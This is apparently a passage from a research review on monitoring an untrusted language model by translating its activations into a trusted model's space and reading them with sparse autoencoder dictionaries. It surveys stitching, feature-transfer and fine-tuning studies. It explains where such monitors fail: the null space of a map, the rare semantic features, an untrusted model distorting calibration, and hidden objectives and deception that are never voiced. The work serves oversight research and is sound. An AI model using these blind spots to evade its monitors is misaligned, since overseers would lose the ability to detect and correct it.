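A theorem gives a more precise reason to expect a linear map. Gorbett and Jana cite it from *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020), and the core of the argument is short. Let f(x) be a language model's final activation after reading text x, and let u(y) be the vector that its output layer stores for token y. The model's probability for y as the next token is proportional to exp(f(x)·u(y)). Comparing y with some fixed token 0 therefore gives

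log p(y|x) − log p(0|x) = f(x)·(u(y) − u(0))

Suppose another model, with final activation f′(x) and output vectors u′(y), assigns the same probabilities to every text. Then the right-hand sides must be equal too. Choose as many tokens as f(x) has dimensions, such that the differences u(y) − u(0) are linearly independent. Put these differences in the columns of a matrix U, and the other model's differences in the columns of U′. Then f(x)U = f′(x)U′, so

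f(x) = f′(x)U′U⁻¹

The matrix U′U⁻¹ is the same for every text, so one linear map translates every final activation exactly.

Gorbett and Jana state that the guarantee holds only when the models have the same architecture, training objective and data distribution. The argument fails if the untrusted model is stronger than the trusted one, because the two then make different predictions. Multiplying by U⁻¹ can magnify even small differences in predictions when the columns of U are nearly dependent. The argument also pairs output tokens, so it assumes a shared vocabulary. It covers only the final activation, since two models can produce the same probabilities from quite different middle layers. Gorbett and Jana reply that the equivalence may still hold approximately when the conditions fail, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

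### Matching features between dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a match between the dictionaries themselves. They ran the same text through two models with the same tokeniser and paired each SAE feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most closely with its own across tokens. They then used SVCCA to test whether the paired features' decoder directions were arranged similarly in the two spaces.

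The score was 0.70 for layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Middle layers matched better than early or late ones. Some groups of related features matched especially well. For example, 24 emotion features in two small Pythia models scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

However, Lan and colleagues usually kept only 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs. They removed features that responded mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. The 0.70 therefore describes features that already looked alike. The Gemma comparison also used only 22,500 tokens. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice, far too few times to identify its partner. Many features that a monitor would watch for are probably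 at least that rare.

Lan and colleagues accept that whole dictionaries do not match and claim only that some parts are highly similar. They add that many features are specific to one SAE. When a feature has no match, the other SAE may therefore have missed a concept that its model does have.

### Stitching within a family

A map works best between two models from the same family, with the same tokeniser and similar training data. Chen and colleagues tested three such pairs by running text through the lower layers of one model, translating the activations, and feeding them into the upper layers of the other. The table gives the loss on next-token prediction, where lower is better.

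| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

The percentages compare each stitched model with the model that supplies its upper layers. A monitor translates from the large model to the small one, which is the direction shown in the last column. The increase of 0.21 for Gemma means that the stitched model typically gives the correct next token about 19 per cent less probability than Gemma 2 2B on its own. The reduction is about 24 per cent for GPT-2 and about 46 per cent for Pythia.

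The maps preserve most of the information the upper layers use, but not all of it, since the small model's upper layers always did better with its own lower layers than with the larger model's. By percentage, the maps do better in the monitor's direction for all three pairs, but the difference is small for GPT-2 and large only for Gemma.

### A sharp divide between families

Some pairs of models from different families hardly match at all. Before building the Universal Activation Bus, Kim and colleagues screened candidate models against Llama-3.2-3B. They fitted ridge maps on 40,000 matched positions halfway through each model's layers, translated each candidate's activations into Llama's space, and checked how often the right text was the nearest of 4,096. Random guessing would succeed 0.02 per cent of the time.

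| Candidate | Right text first | Explained variance, candidate to Llama | Explained variance, Llama to candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.356 | 0.408 |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.444 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.102 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | −0.052 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | −0.030 | 0.180 |
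| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | −0.040 | 0.100 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | −1.334 | 0.300 |

Every candidate scored either at least 90 per cent or at most 5 per cent, far from the 50 per cent threshold, and using Qwen as the reference gave the same division. Because the division is clear and the screen needs no labels, a team would quickly know whether its pair was workable.

It is less clear why the five models failed. The Apertus result suggests a numerical problem. A map fitted on 40,000 positions should rarely do much worse on new text than guessing the average, but a few enormous activation values could cause this. It seems unlikely that the five represent language in a fundamentally different way, since they are ordinary language models. If the problem is numerical, better normalisation might allow some of the rejected models to pass. A model that fails against Llama might also still map onto another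 model in its own family. Chen and colleagues successfully stitched two Gemma 2 models, so a team whose untrusted model fails the screen could try a small model from the same family as the trusted model, though the two may share flaws from their common training data.

Even the successful maps explained less than half of the variance. Kim and colleagues report figures near 0.98 for the finished Bus, but those measure a round trip from one model into the common space and back to the same model.

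When Kim and colleagues trained the Bus on all five compatible models together, the right text came first in 99.8 to 100 per cent of searches among 3,600 passages from the same mixture as the calibration text. On the texts about nine other subjects, the right text came first in 64 to 79 per cent of searches and was in the top ten in 81 to 90 per cent. Ten more models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters joined a version trained on four models and reached at least 99.9 per cent on the calibration mixture. All ten came from the same families as those four (Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon), so this test shows that the method works across sizes but does not cover new families.

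#### Behavioural axes

Monitoring depends less on identifying a passage than on whether a property such as toxicity has the same direction in both models. Two of the Bus's designers, Kim and Han, had already used projections onto anchors to study such directions in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026). In the Bus's common space, Kim and colleagues computed an axis for each of the nine subjects by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set. Two models' axes for the same subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.815, compared with −0.014 for different subjects.

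This is more relevant to monitoring than retrieval is, but some of the contrasts are crude. The toxicity axis compares toxic online comments with news articles, so it may partly reflect the difference between comments and news. The refusal axis is more convincing because its harmful and benign requests come from the same dataset.

### Speaking through another model's output layer

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana use a more demanding test than retrieval. They map one model's final activation into a second model's space and use the second model's frozen output layer to produce the next token. The first model then takes that token as input, and the process repeats. If the mapping is poor, errors accumulate and the text becomes gibberish.

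The paper reports tests on 34 ordered pairs of models and lists scores for 29. Two strong language models graded the answers to 100 instructions on a scale from 1 to 10. The successful pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7, about 60 to 70 per cent of what large models scored on their own. The failed pairs among the larger models scored below 2, as did every pair whose source model had fewer than 2 billion parameters.

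The best predictor of success was how similarly the two models split text into tokens. Among the 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the share of tokens that matched position by position correlated with text quality at 0.898, and vocabulary overlap correlated with it at 0.822. But these pairs reuse a small set of models, and all seven of the listed failures among larger models had Gemma 3, Mistral-7B or Mistral-Nemo as the target, so something else about those targets could be responsible. Token matching is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why mapping Mistral-Nemo onto Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13 while the reverse scored only 1.86.

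Tokenisers would matter for this test in particular because the source model may be preparing a token that the target's output layer lacks. Suppose the source is about to write "1989" and its tokeniser starts with "198". Its final activation prepares that piece, but the target may only have "1989" as a whole. A monitor doesn't have to write anything, so it can avoid much of this problem by comparing activations only at shared token boundaries. Gorbett and Jana's multiple-choice results support this explanation, because each answer is a single letter, which is much easier to pass on than a paragraph. Qwen2.5-7B answered 68 per cent of questions correctly through the output layer of Gemma-3-270M, only two points below its own score, although Qwen and Gemma tokenisers match on less than a quarter of tokens.

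The two papers seem to disagree about Apertus-8B, which failed Kim and colleagues' screen but worked in *Ventriloquist LLMs*. The difference may be mostly due to the direction of the mapping. Apertus is always the target in the pairs that *Ventriloquist LLMs* lists. Kim and colleagues' maps from Llama into Apertus also worked moderately well, with an explained variance of 0.300, and only their maps out of Apertus failed.

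Gorbett and Jana also tested how much a map depends on its calibration text, using embedding models and fixed classifiers. When they fitted the map on text from the task itself, accuracy usually fell by only a few points. When they fitted it on Wikipedia and film reviews, accuracy at sorting news by topic was 71 to 86 per cent, against 92 to 93 for classifiers trained on the target's full data. Accuracy at sorting questions by type was only 58 to 66 per cent, against 95 to 97. Adding 128 examples from the task raised the question accuracy to 81 to 87 per cent. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relationship between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task, but the question results suggest that a monitoring team should calibrate partly on text close to what it wants to detect.

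### Do middle layers match or not?

Gorbett and Jana's depth sweep appears to contradict the quite good results seen so far for maps between middle layers. They fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths, then tested them on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, accuracy was zero in both directions. Random guessing would have scored about 25 per cent, but the output consisted of fragments of rare words rather than valid answers. At the last layer, accuracy was 70 per cent from Qwen to Llama and 58 per cent from Llama to Qwen. One layer earlier, the figures were 67 per cent and zero.

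Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility is confined to the last one or two layers and is not evidence of shared reasoning. If they are right, this is a problem for the monitoring proposal, because the features in most dictionaries of interest come from earlier layers.

The choice of models probably doesn't explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues connected Qwen2.5-7B (at layer 20 of 28) and Llama-3.1-8B (at layer 16 of 32) to the Bus, and retrieval was nearly perfect for both. That Llama is a close relative of the one in the sweep.

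Normalisation might explain part of it. Kim and colleagues standardise every activation, while Gorbett and Jana don't mention doing so, and a few directions with very large values could therefore dominate their fit. But Chen and colleagues also used unnormalised activations and got good results in middle layers, at least within model families.

The most likely explanation is the test. A model's output layer is trained to decode final activations. Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues insert a translated activation halfway up a model and then run the remaining layers. Gorbett and Jana describe decoding through the target's output layer and do not mention running the layers in between. If they skipped those layers, even a perfect translation of a middle activation could fail, because the target's own middle activation might also decode to nonsense. The results one layer from the end fit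 this explanation, because accuracy there would depend on how much the target's last layer changes the activation, which could easily differ between Llama and Qwen.

Gorbett and Jana also report that their maps fitted the training pairs to within about 10⁻¹² at every depth. This can't be the translation error, because no linear map between independently trained models would fit 1.55 million pairs so exactly with only about 4,000 coefficients for each output number. The figure probably describes how precisely the software solved the regression, so the quality of the middle-layer translations is unknown.

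A few experiments on the same two models would settle the matter:

- Send the target's own middle-layer activations straight to its output layer. If accuracy is zero here too, the sweep says nothing about whether middle layers match.
- Insert the translated activations at the target's matching layer, run the remaining layers, and score the same questions. If accuracy is still zero while the target's own activations work, the maps are at fault.
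- Repeat the second test with and without standardising the activations.
- Measure retrieval and explained variance for the sweep's own middle-layer maps.

Until somebody does this, the sweep is weak evidence against mapping middle layers. Gorbett and Jana's caution about shared reasoning still makes sense, because retrieval shows only that two models keep enough information to tell texts apart.

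### A strong model read by a weak one

Gorbett and Jana report that strong models produce good output when using weak models' output layers, but not the other way round. The table gives the models' scores on 100 MMLU questions.

| Stronger and weaker model | Scores on their own | Stronger through weaker | Weaker through stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | 70 and 58 | 68 | 48 |
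| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B | 70 and 42 | 69 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-270M | 70 and 22 | 68 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B | 58 and 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-270M | 58 and 22 | 49 | 20 |

Most of the asymmetry arises because weak models answer fewer questions correctly. It looks larger when each result is compared with the score of the model that supplies the output layer. The source model's own score is the fairer baseline, because the source model computes the answer. Against that baseline, strong-to-weak maps lose about 3 points on average and weak-to-strong maps about 7. With only 100 questions, a single score can easily be off by 5 points. In the depth sweep, Llama-3-8B matched its own score of 58 per cent through Qwen's output layer, compared with 48 per cent here.

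The result is still encouraging for monitoring. On its own, Gemma-3-270M scores 22 per cent, no better than guessing. Yet its output layer decoded the answers of a model about 28 times its size almost as well as that model's own output layer did. Ridge regression had fitted the map to imitate Gemma's activations, but the translated activations carried knowledge that Gemma lacks, as a monitor needs them to.

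However, the weak model contributed a way of expressing four letters, which every language model has. The experiment doesn't show that a weak model's dictionary contains a feature for every concept that matters in the stronger model, or that the map would translate an unfamiliar concept into anything useful. It also used final activations, where a model has already turned its conclusion into a next token. An untrusted model that intends to deceive may never turn the relevant thought into a token.

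Mapping between models of different sizes may also lose more information than these scores suggest. When Kim and colleagues connected Qwen3-14B to the Bus, retrieval still ranked the right text first at least 99.9 per cent of the time, but the round trip preserved only 59 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 98 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B. Checking retrieval alone would miss this loss. Width seems to matter more than the number of parameters, since Falcon3-10B kept 97 per cent.

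## What does the trusted model's dictionary recover from translated activations?

To test directly whether a dictionary lookup works, researchers can run the trusted model's SAE on translated activations and check whether the right features become active. Retrieval and explained variance don't show directly whether the lookup will work. Chen and colleagues ran the SAE test within model families, and Puri and colleagues ran a related test across them. In the easiest case, the untrusted model is a fine-tuned copy of the trusted one, and the dictionary may work without a map.

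### The borrowed encoder

Let P↓ and b↓ be the matrix and offset of the map from the untrusted model down to the trusted one, and let P↑ and b↑ be those of the map back up. Chen and colleagues translate the untrusted model's activation h down, run the trusted model's SAE on it, and translate the result back up:

ĥ = [σ((hP↓ + b↓)W_e + b_e)W_d + b_d]P↑ + b↑

Multiplying out the brackets gives

ĥ = σ(h(P↓W_e) + (b↓W_e + b_e))(W_dP↑) + (b_dP↑ + b↑)

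This is an ordinary SAE on the untrusted model, with the merged encoder introduced earlier. A monitor reads only the feature strengths, so it needs just the encoder. The decoder and the upward map are needed only to reconstruct h.

In the earlier toy examples, the ridge map had the rows (0, 1.6), (−0.8, 0) and (0, 0) and no offset, and the SAE had the encoder columns (1, −0.75) for chess and (0, 1.25) for secrecy. Multiplying them gives a borrowed encoder with the columns (−1.2, −0.8, 0) for chess and (2, 0, 0) for secrecy. For the untrusted model's activation (1, 0, 0), this encoder computes −1.2 for chess, which σ sets to zero, and 2 for secrecy. The reading for (1, 0, 5) is the same, because the third entry of both columns is zero.

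The choice of σ affects what the SAE outputs when a translation is bad. Chen and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia and GPT-2 use TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so they output k features even for a garbled input. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, so an unfamiliar activation can produce few features or none. That seems better for a monitor. The derivation assumes that the SAE receives unmodified activations. Some published SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each activation first, which is not an affine step, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

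### Reconstruction with a borrowed SAE

Chen and colleagues measured the share of variance each SAE leaves unexplained and how much next-token loss rises when its reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, original SAE on small model | Unexplained variance, borrowed SAE on large model | Added loss, original | Added loss, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
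| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The original SAE scores 0.21 on Gemma 2 2B, the model it was trained for, and the borrowed SAE scores 0.42 on Gemma 2 9B. Neither figure is the score of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B, which would be the natural comparison.

All the borrowed scores depend on the upward map, so they include errors that a monitor never makes. A rough calculation can separate these out. For Gemma, sending the larger model's activations down and back up with no SAE in between adds 0.30 to the loss, and the original SAE adds 0.50 in its own model. The total of 0.80 is close to the 0.85 that the borrowed SAE adds, so the SAE seems to handle translated activations about as well as native ones. The same sum gives only 0.12 for GPT-2 and 0.51 for Pythia, far below the 0.96 and 2.16 that Chen and colleagues measured.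 These gaps are large enough to matter even though the loss increases need not add exactly.

The inversion penalty might explain the poor reconstruction scores, since it makes the downward map keep information that the smaller model does not represent. If the map stores this information in directions along which the smaller model's own activations hardly vary, the SAE would have no features for it and would discard it. The feature readings could then be better than the scores suggest.

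A team could also continue training the borrowed SAE on the untrusted model's activations. For Pythia-160M, this reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less compute than training from scratch. The features' directions also changed less during training than those of randomly initialised features, so many labels might still apply, although people would have to check them again. *SharedSAE* instead keeps the dictionary frozen and trains a new encoder and decoder for each added model, which came close to the reconstruction quality of a dedicated SAE. Both approaches lose part of the original appeal, because the encoder is now trained on the untrusted model's activations.

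### Probes built from borrowed features

Chen and colleagues also tested whether translated features can classify text. They used sparse probes, classifiers that take only k of a dictionary's features as input. To choose the features for a property, they computed each feature's average strength on texts with the property, subtracted its average on texts without it, and kept the k features with the largest differences. They did this for Pythia-70M on eight datasets, with k between 1 and 50, and then applied the same features to translated activations from Pythia-160M.

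The small model's probe, reused unchanged, did significantly better than a probe on random features for most datasets, but poorly on the code and language datasets. After the probe was retrained on the larger model using the same borrowed features, its accuracy almost matched that of features from the larger model's own SAE, including on code and language. GPT-2 showed the same pattern.

The borrowed features therefore carry the information, but their strengths shift in translation, so a threshold that worked in the trusted model may be wrong for the untrusted one. This could affect watch-list rules such as "raise a flag if secrecy exceeds 2", which are one-feature probes that nobody has retrained. Retraining needs labelled examples from the untrusted model, which are easy to get for programming languages but hard to get for deception. A correction that needs no labels would be to reset each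 threshold so that the feature is active as often on translated activations as on the trusted model's own, though this can't repair a feature that activates on the wrong text after translation.

Chen and colleagues also trained probes on Pythia-70M's whole activation, without a dictionary. These probes, applied unchanged to translated activations, were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. If a team already knows which property it wants to detect and has labelled examples for the trusted model, transferring an ordinary probe may be better. The dictionary is more useful for properties that nobody thought to train a probe for.

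### Structural and semantic features

An average over datasets can hide large differences between features, so Chen and colleagues also scored each feature separately. They first sorted the features into structural ones, which respond to the form of a sentence, and semantic ones, which respond to its content.

To sort the features, they drew sentences from a large corpus and asked Gemma 2 9B to rewrite each one five times, keeping the grammar, punctuation and function words but replacing the content words with unrelated ones. "We packed socks, maps, and tea" might become "They painted wolves, doors, and clouds". A feature for the last comma in a list would be active on both, while a feature for clothing would be active only on the first. Features that were active on all six versions of a sentence counted as structural, and all others as semantic.

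The method is easy to run but noisy. In one set, every version began with "But", so a feature for that word would count as structural. The method classified a feature for words ending in "-bility" as semantic.

To score a feature, Chen and colleagues multiplied its strength at each token by how strongly its decoder direction favours the actual next token. They computed this for the original feature in the small model and the transferred version in the large model, then correlated the two across tokens. A high score means the feature is active on the same tokens and favours the same next tokens in both models.

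In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features made up most of both the highest and the lowest scores. The pattern was roughly similar in Pythia and Gemma, including a cluster of semantic features that did not transfer.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Structural features tend to be active more often, so they account for more of the variance and squared error favours them. Larger models may also use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while handling grammar much as smaller models do. If frequency is the problem, adding more text about a rare concept to the calibration set should help, but it may not help if the larger model represents the concept differently.

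Most concepts on a monitor's watch list, such as deception or sabotage, would be semantic and rare. An average score is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and a team would have to check each feature separately. The team could run text about the concept through both models and correlate the feature's strength on translated activations with its strength on the trusted model's own activations. This correlation would suit a monitor better than Chen and colleagues' score, which also depends on the decoder and can be low even when detection works.

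### A Gemma dictionary for other model families

Puri and colleagues ran the broadest test of a borrowed dictionary, using their method Atlas-Alignment. They aligned SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with GPT-2, three Qwen 2.5 models, Ministral-8B, and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B (the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1). They fitted the alignment on 500,000 sentences from the Pile, a large public text collection, and tested it on another 500,000. The sentences averaged about 30 tokens.

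The alignment is a matrix with one row for each component of the untrusted model's layer and one column for each Gemma feature. Puri and colleagues compared five ways of filling it in:

- **Covariance** records how far a component and a feature rise and fall together across sentences.
- **Correlation** does the same after putting all of them on the same scale.
- **Linear regression** predicts each component from all the Gemma features at once.
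- **Semantic Lens** takes the sentences on which a component is strongest and averages their Gemma feature strengths.
- **Orthogonal Procrustes** finds the best rotation or reflection.

The detection test used 100 randomly chosen Gemma features. Once the rows of the matrix are rescaled, each feature's column gives a direction in the untrusted model's space. Puri and colleagues ranked the test sentences by how closely the untrusted model's activations pointed in that direction, then checked whether the top sentences were the ones that activated the feature in Gemma. This method resembles the borrowed encoder but is simpler, since it uses one direction per concept and leaves out the SAE's thresholds.

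The retrieval test worked the other way round, starting from a component of layer 19 in the instruction-tuned Llama. A language model wrote 20 sentences to fit the component's description. Puri and colleagues averaged Gemma's feature strengths over these sentences, mapped the average into Llama's space, and checked how highly the original component ranked. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the original component's rank. A score of 1 means the original component always ranked first.

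| Method | Detection, AUROC | Detection, average precision | Retrieval, mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Covariance | 0.77–0.82 | 0.16–0.24 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | 0.77–0.82 | 0.16–0.24 | 0.25 |
| Linear regression | 0.73–0.81 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.03 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.70–0.78 | 0.11–0.19 | 0.80 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.81–0.86 | 0.36–0.49 | 0.97 |

The ranges cover GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and five layers of the instruction-tuned Llama. The base Llama scored almost the same as the instruction-tuned one, and the reasoning version scored slightly lower. Scores varied about as much between layers of one model as between models. Ministral tied for the best score, although a Mistral model from the same company had failed the compatibility screen for the Universal Activation Bus. The two results are hard to compare because of the different models and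 the pooled activations, but Ministral's score is at least a reason not to rule out a whole model family.

Linear regression did badly, and it got worse with more data. Its retrieval score fell from 0.85 with 10,000 sentences to 0.03 with 500,000. Fitting noise can't be the only problem, because more data should then have helped. The coefficients may measure the wrong thing. They estimate how a component changes when one Gemma feature changes and all the others stay fixed, but related features tend to be active together, so a component that responds to chess may get its largest coefficients from features that have little to do with chess. Procrustes improved steadily with more data before levelling off. Its average precision on layer 19 of Llama was 0.21 with 1,000 sentences, 0.46 with 50,000 and 0.49 with 250,000, after which it stopped rising.

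#### Why retrieval is easier than detection

Semantic Lens was the second-best method at retrieval but the worst at detection, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The retrieval score of 0.97 therefore doesn't imply a nearly perfect monitor.

Errors matter less in retrieval than in monitoring. Averaging over 20 sentences removes much of the noise, reducing it by a factor of about 4.5 if the errors are independent. The averaged query also draws on many Gemma features, so an error in one has little effect. A monitor, by contrast, usually has to judge one piece of text, and a watch-list rule may depend on a single feature.

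Puri and colleagues also kept a component only if it had a reliable description and its 20 sentences activated it more strongly than any other component in Llama itself, which left 454 candidates. This filtering is reasonable for testing the translation on its own, but we can't tell from the result how many of the layer's components a team could find. The reported chance levels are also for a search among those 454 candidates. The layer has 14,336 components, and searching all of them would be much harder.

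A label can also become inaccurate when it is applied to another model. Puri and colleagues looked up a Gemma feature for dreams in several versions of Llama. In one layer of the base model, the best match responded to a passage about how real dreams feel. In the instruction-tuned model, it responded to a passage about a hallucination caused by tiredness, and in the reasoning version, to one about someone falling asleep on a plane. These ideas are related, but a monitor that labeled them "dreams" would be misleading.

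They also combined several Gemma features about secrets and deception into one query and found two relevant components in layer 12 of the base Llama. This is closer to what a monitoring team would want, and combining features should make a watch list more robust. But the example only shows that the method can find where a model represents deception as a topic, not that it can catch a model that is deceiving someone.

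#### What the average precision means for someone reading flags

The best average precision was 0.49, so about half of the flags on sentences would be correct. That is about ten times better than guessing, since the chosen features were active in Gemma on about 4.6 per cent of sentences.

The share of correct flags depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a feature is active on 46,000 of a million sentences, and the monitor correctly flags half of these but also raises 23,000 false flags. It then wrongly flags 2.4 per cent of the other sentences. If the concept appeared in only 100 of a million sentences and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, it would raise 50 correct flags and about 24,100 false ones. A reader would have to go through about 480 flags for each correct one.

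A monitor that uses only strong activations might do better than this figure, because the test counts a sentence as positive even if the feature is only weakly active, and weak activations are often hard to interpret. A monitor might also do worse, because the 100 features were a random sample and none of the test sentences came from a misbehaving model.

Another limit is that the test measures only agreement with Gemma. A flag counts as correct if the feature was active when Gemma processed the same sentence. If Llama's activations represented secrecy and Gemma's did not, the test would count a flag for secrecy as a false alarm, even though such cases are the main reason to build a monitor.

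### When the untrusted model is a fine-tuned copy

Developers usually turn a base model into a product by training it further, and people may distrust the product because of that training. Developers could then use the base model as the trusted model and apply its dictionary directly to the product's activations. Both models have the same number of dimensions, so no directions are lost. This also requires no translation map, which the untrusted model could distort through its behaviour on calibration text. But the trusted model is no weaker than the untrusted one here, so people's trust in it has to come from examining it.

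In 2024, interpretability researchers applied SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model to the chat versions. Replacing the chat models' activations with these SAEs' reconstructions gave almost the same next-token loss as using SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. The base-model SAEs did worse on fewer than 1 per cent of tokens, which the researchers excluded. These were mostly line breaks and the marker at the start of a text, whose activations are unusually large. Training the base-model SAEs on 5 million more tokens fixed the problem, whereas training an SAE from scratch took 800 million.

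The same approach failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version had unusually different weights from the base. A follow-up tested two more specialised models. For a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, the base SAE's explained variance fell only from 0.68 to 0.58. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on Python, it fell from 0.97 to −10.27, far worse than always guessing the average. Comparing the base and fine-tuned activations would have predicted this, since their average cosine similarity was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Even in the Gemma model, about a tenth of the sampled features stayed closely correlated with their original activity.

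Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that dictionaries still work after moderate changes to a model. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of generating text from left to right. SAEs trained on a base model also worked on its instruction-tuned version at every layer they tested except the deepest.

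Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six methods that teach a model which answers people prefer. They then used each original model's SAE to track one feature per model across all six methods. The feature mostly stayed active, but one method, ORPO, strongly suppressed it in Llama and Qwen, though not in SmolLM. ORPO also cut Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, while SmolLM's barely changed. The suppression may therefore be a side effect of general damage to the model, which a developer would notice anyway. One feature per model is also very little evidence about a dictionary with thousands of features.

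Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run it. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied published SAEs to pruned models. Removing the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B raised unexplained variance from 0.011 to 0.077, so the dictionary still explained over 90 per cent of the variance, but the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Anyone who reuses a dictionary should therefore track the number of active features as well as the explained variance. Wanda, a more careful pruning method, raised unexplained variance only to 0.024 when it also removed half of the weights.

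Changes in the readings can also be useful in themselves. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, then used the original SAE to identify which features each task had disrupted. It rightly argues that any change in the readings must reflect a real change in the model, because the SAE stays fixed. But the labels may misdescribe that change, because the new activations may lie outside the range on which the SAE was accurate. The SAE would then represent something new with the nearest old features.

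This is most worrying when fine-tuning gives the model a new goal. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested such a case with a labelled dictionary built from several models. The method describes a new model using the labelled features and keeps whatever they don't explain in a separate residual channel. The experiment trained three hidden objectives into a Mistral model and a Qwen model, neither of which was used to build the dictionary that audited it. In all six cases, the hidden objective appeared as the top-ranked component of the residual channel, which a monitor that looks only at labelled features would have discarded.

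## What happens to a concept the trusted model does not have?

Some of what the untrusted model represents never reaches the trusted model's dictionary, because a map into a smaller space has to drop something.

### The null space

In an affine map T(h) = hP + b from the untrusted model's d_U dimensions to the trusted model's smaller d_T, the matrix P has rank at most d_T. The vectors n for which nP = 0 then form a space of at least d_U − d_T dimensions, the null space. Adding any of them to an activation has no effect on the translation:

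(h + n)P + b = hP + nP + b = hP + b

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) lists an activation width of 3,584 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 2,304 for the 2-billion-parameter model. Any affine map from the larger model's activations to the smaller model's therefore has a null space of at least 1,280 dimensions, more than a third of the larger model's width. A bigger dictionary would not recover the lost information, because it computes every feature strength from the mapped activation, hP + b. Chen and colleagues note the same limit in the SAEs they carried into larger models, and think it partly explains why those SAEs reconstructed activations poorly. Nonlinear maps have no null space in this sense, but a continuous map into fewer dimensions must still send some different activations to the same point.

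This would be harmless if the larger model's activations varied in only 2,304 directions. They probably use more, since the larger Gemma's predictions got noticeably worse when its activations were mapped into the smaller model's space and back. And these two models should be an easy pair, because the Gemma Team trained both to imitate a still larger model's predictions.

The difference in width sets only a minimum size for the null space. The directions in the null space depend on how the map is fitted.

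### A worked example

Suppose the untrusted model has two concepts, "exams" and "this is a test of me", and its activations have two numbers. If a and c are the strengths of these concepts, the activation is

h = a(1, 0) + c(0.6, 0.8)

The trusted model has only the concept "exams", and its activation is the single number a. Suppose an input has nothing to do with exams but strongly activates the other concept, so that a = 0, c = 5 and h = (3, 4). The correct reading for "exams" is then zero.

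If c never occurs in the calibration text, every calibration activation has the form (a, 0), and the map h₁ + kh₂ fits perfectly for every k. The minimum-norm solution, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty shrinks, sets k to zero. The map is then h₁, and the monitor reports "exams, strength 3", which is a false report of a concept the trusted model has.

If c does occur in the calibration text, independently of a, only the map h₁ − 0.75h₂ fits. It equals a, because h₁ = a + 0.6c and h₂ = 0.8c. For the activation (3, 4) it gives 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, so the reading for "exams" is correct and the output contains no trace of c. The direction (0.6, 0.8) now spans the map's null space. Regression leads to this map because c doesn't help predict the trusted model's activation, and including it would only add errors.

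With ridge regression and only a few examples of c, the result lies between these two cases. If a has variance 1, c has a small variance v, and λ is the penalty divided by the number of calibration positions, the reading is roughly 3λ/(0.64v + λ). This reading falls from 3 towards 0 as the number of examples of c grows.

Calibrating on examples of bad behaviour, as advised earlier, makes the map more accurate for concepts that both models have, but it also trains the map to ignore any concept that only the untrusted model has. A false report may even be more useful to a monitoring team than no report, since someone who investigates why "exams" is active on a text without exams might find the real cause.

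### Round-trip error as an alarm

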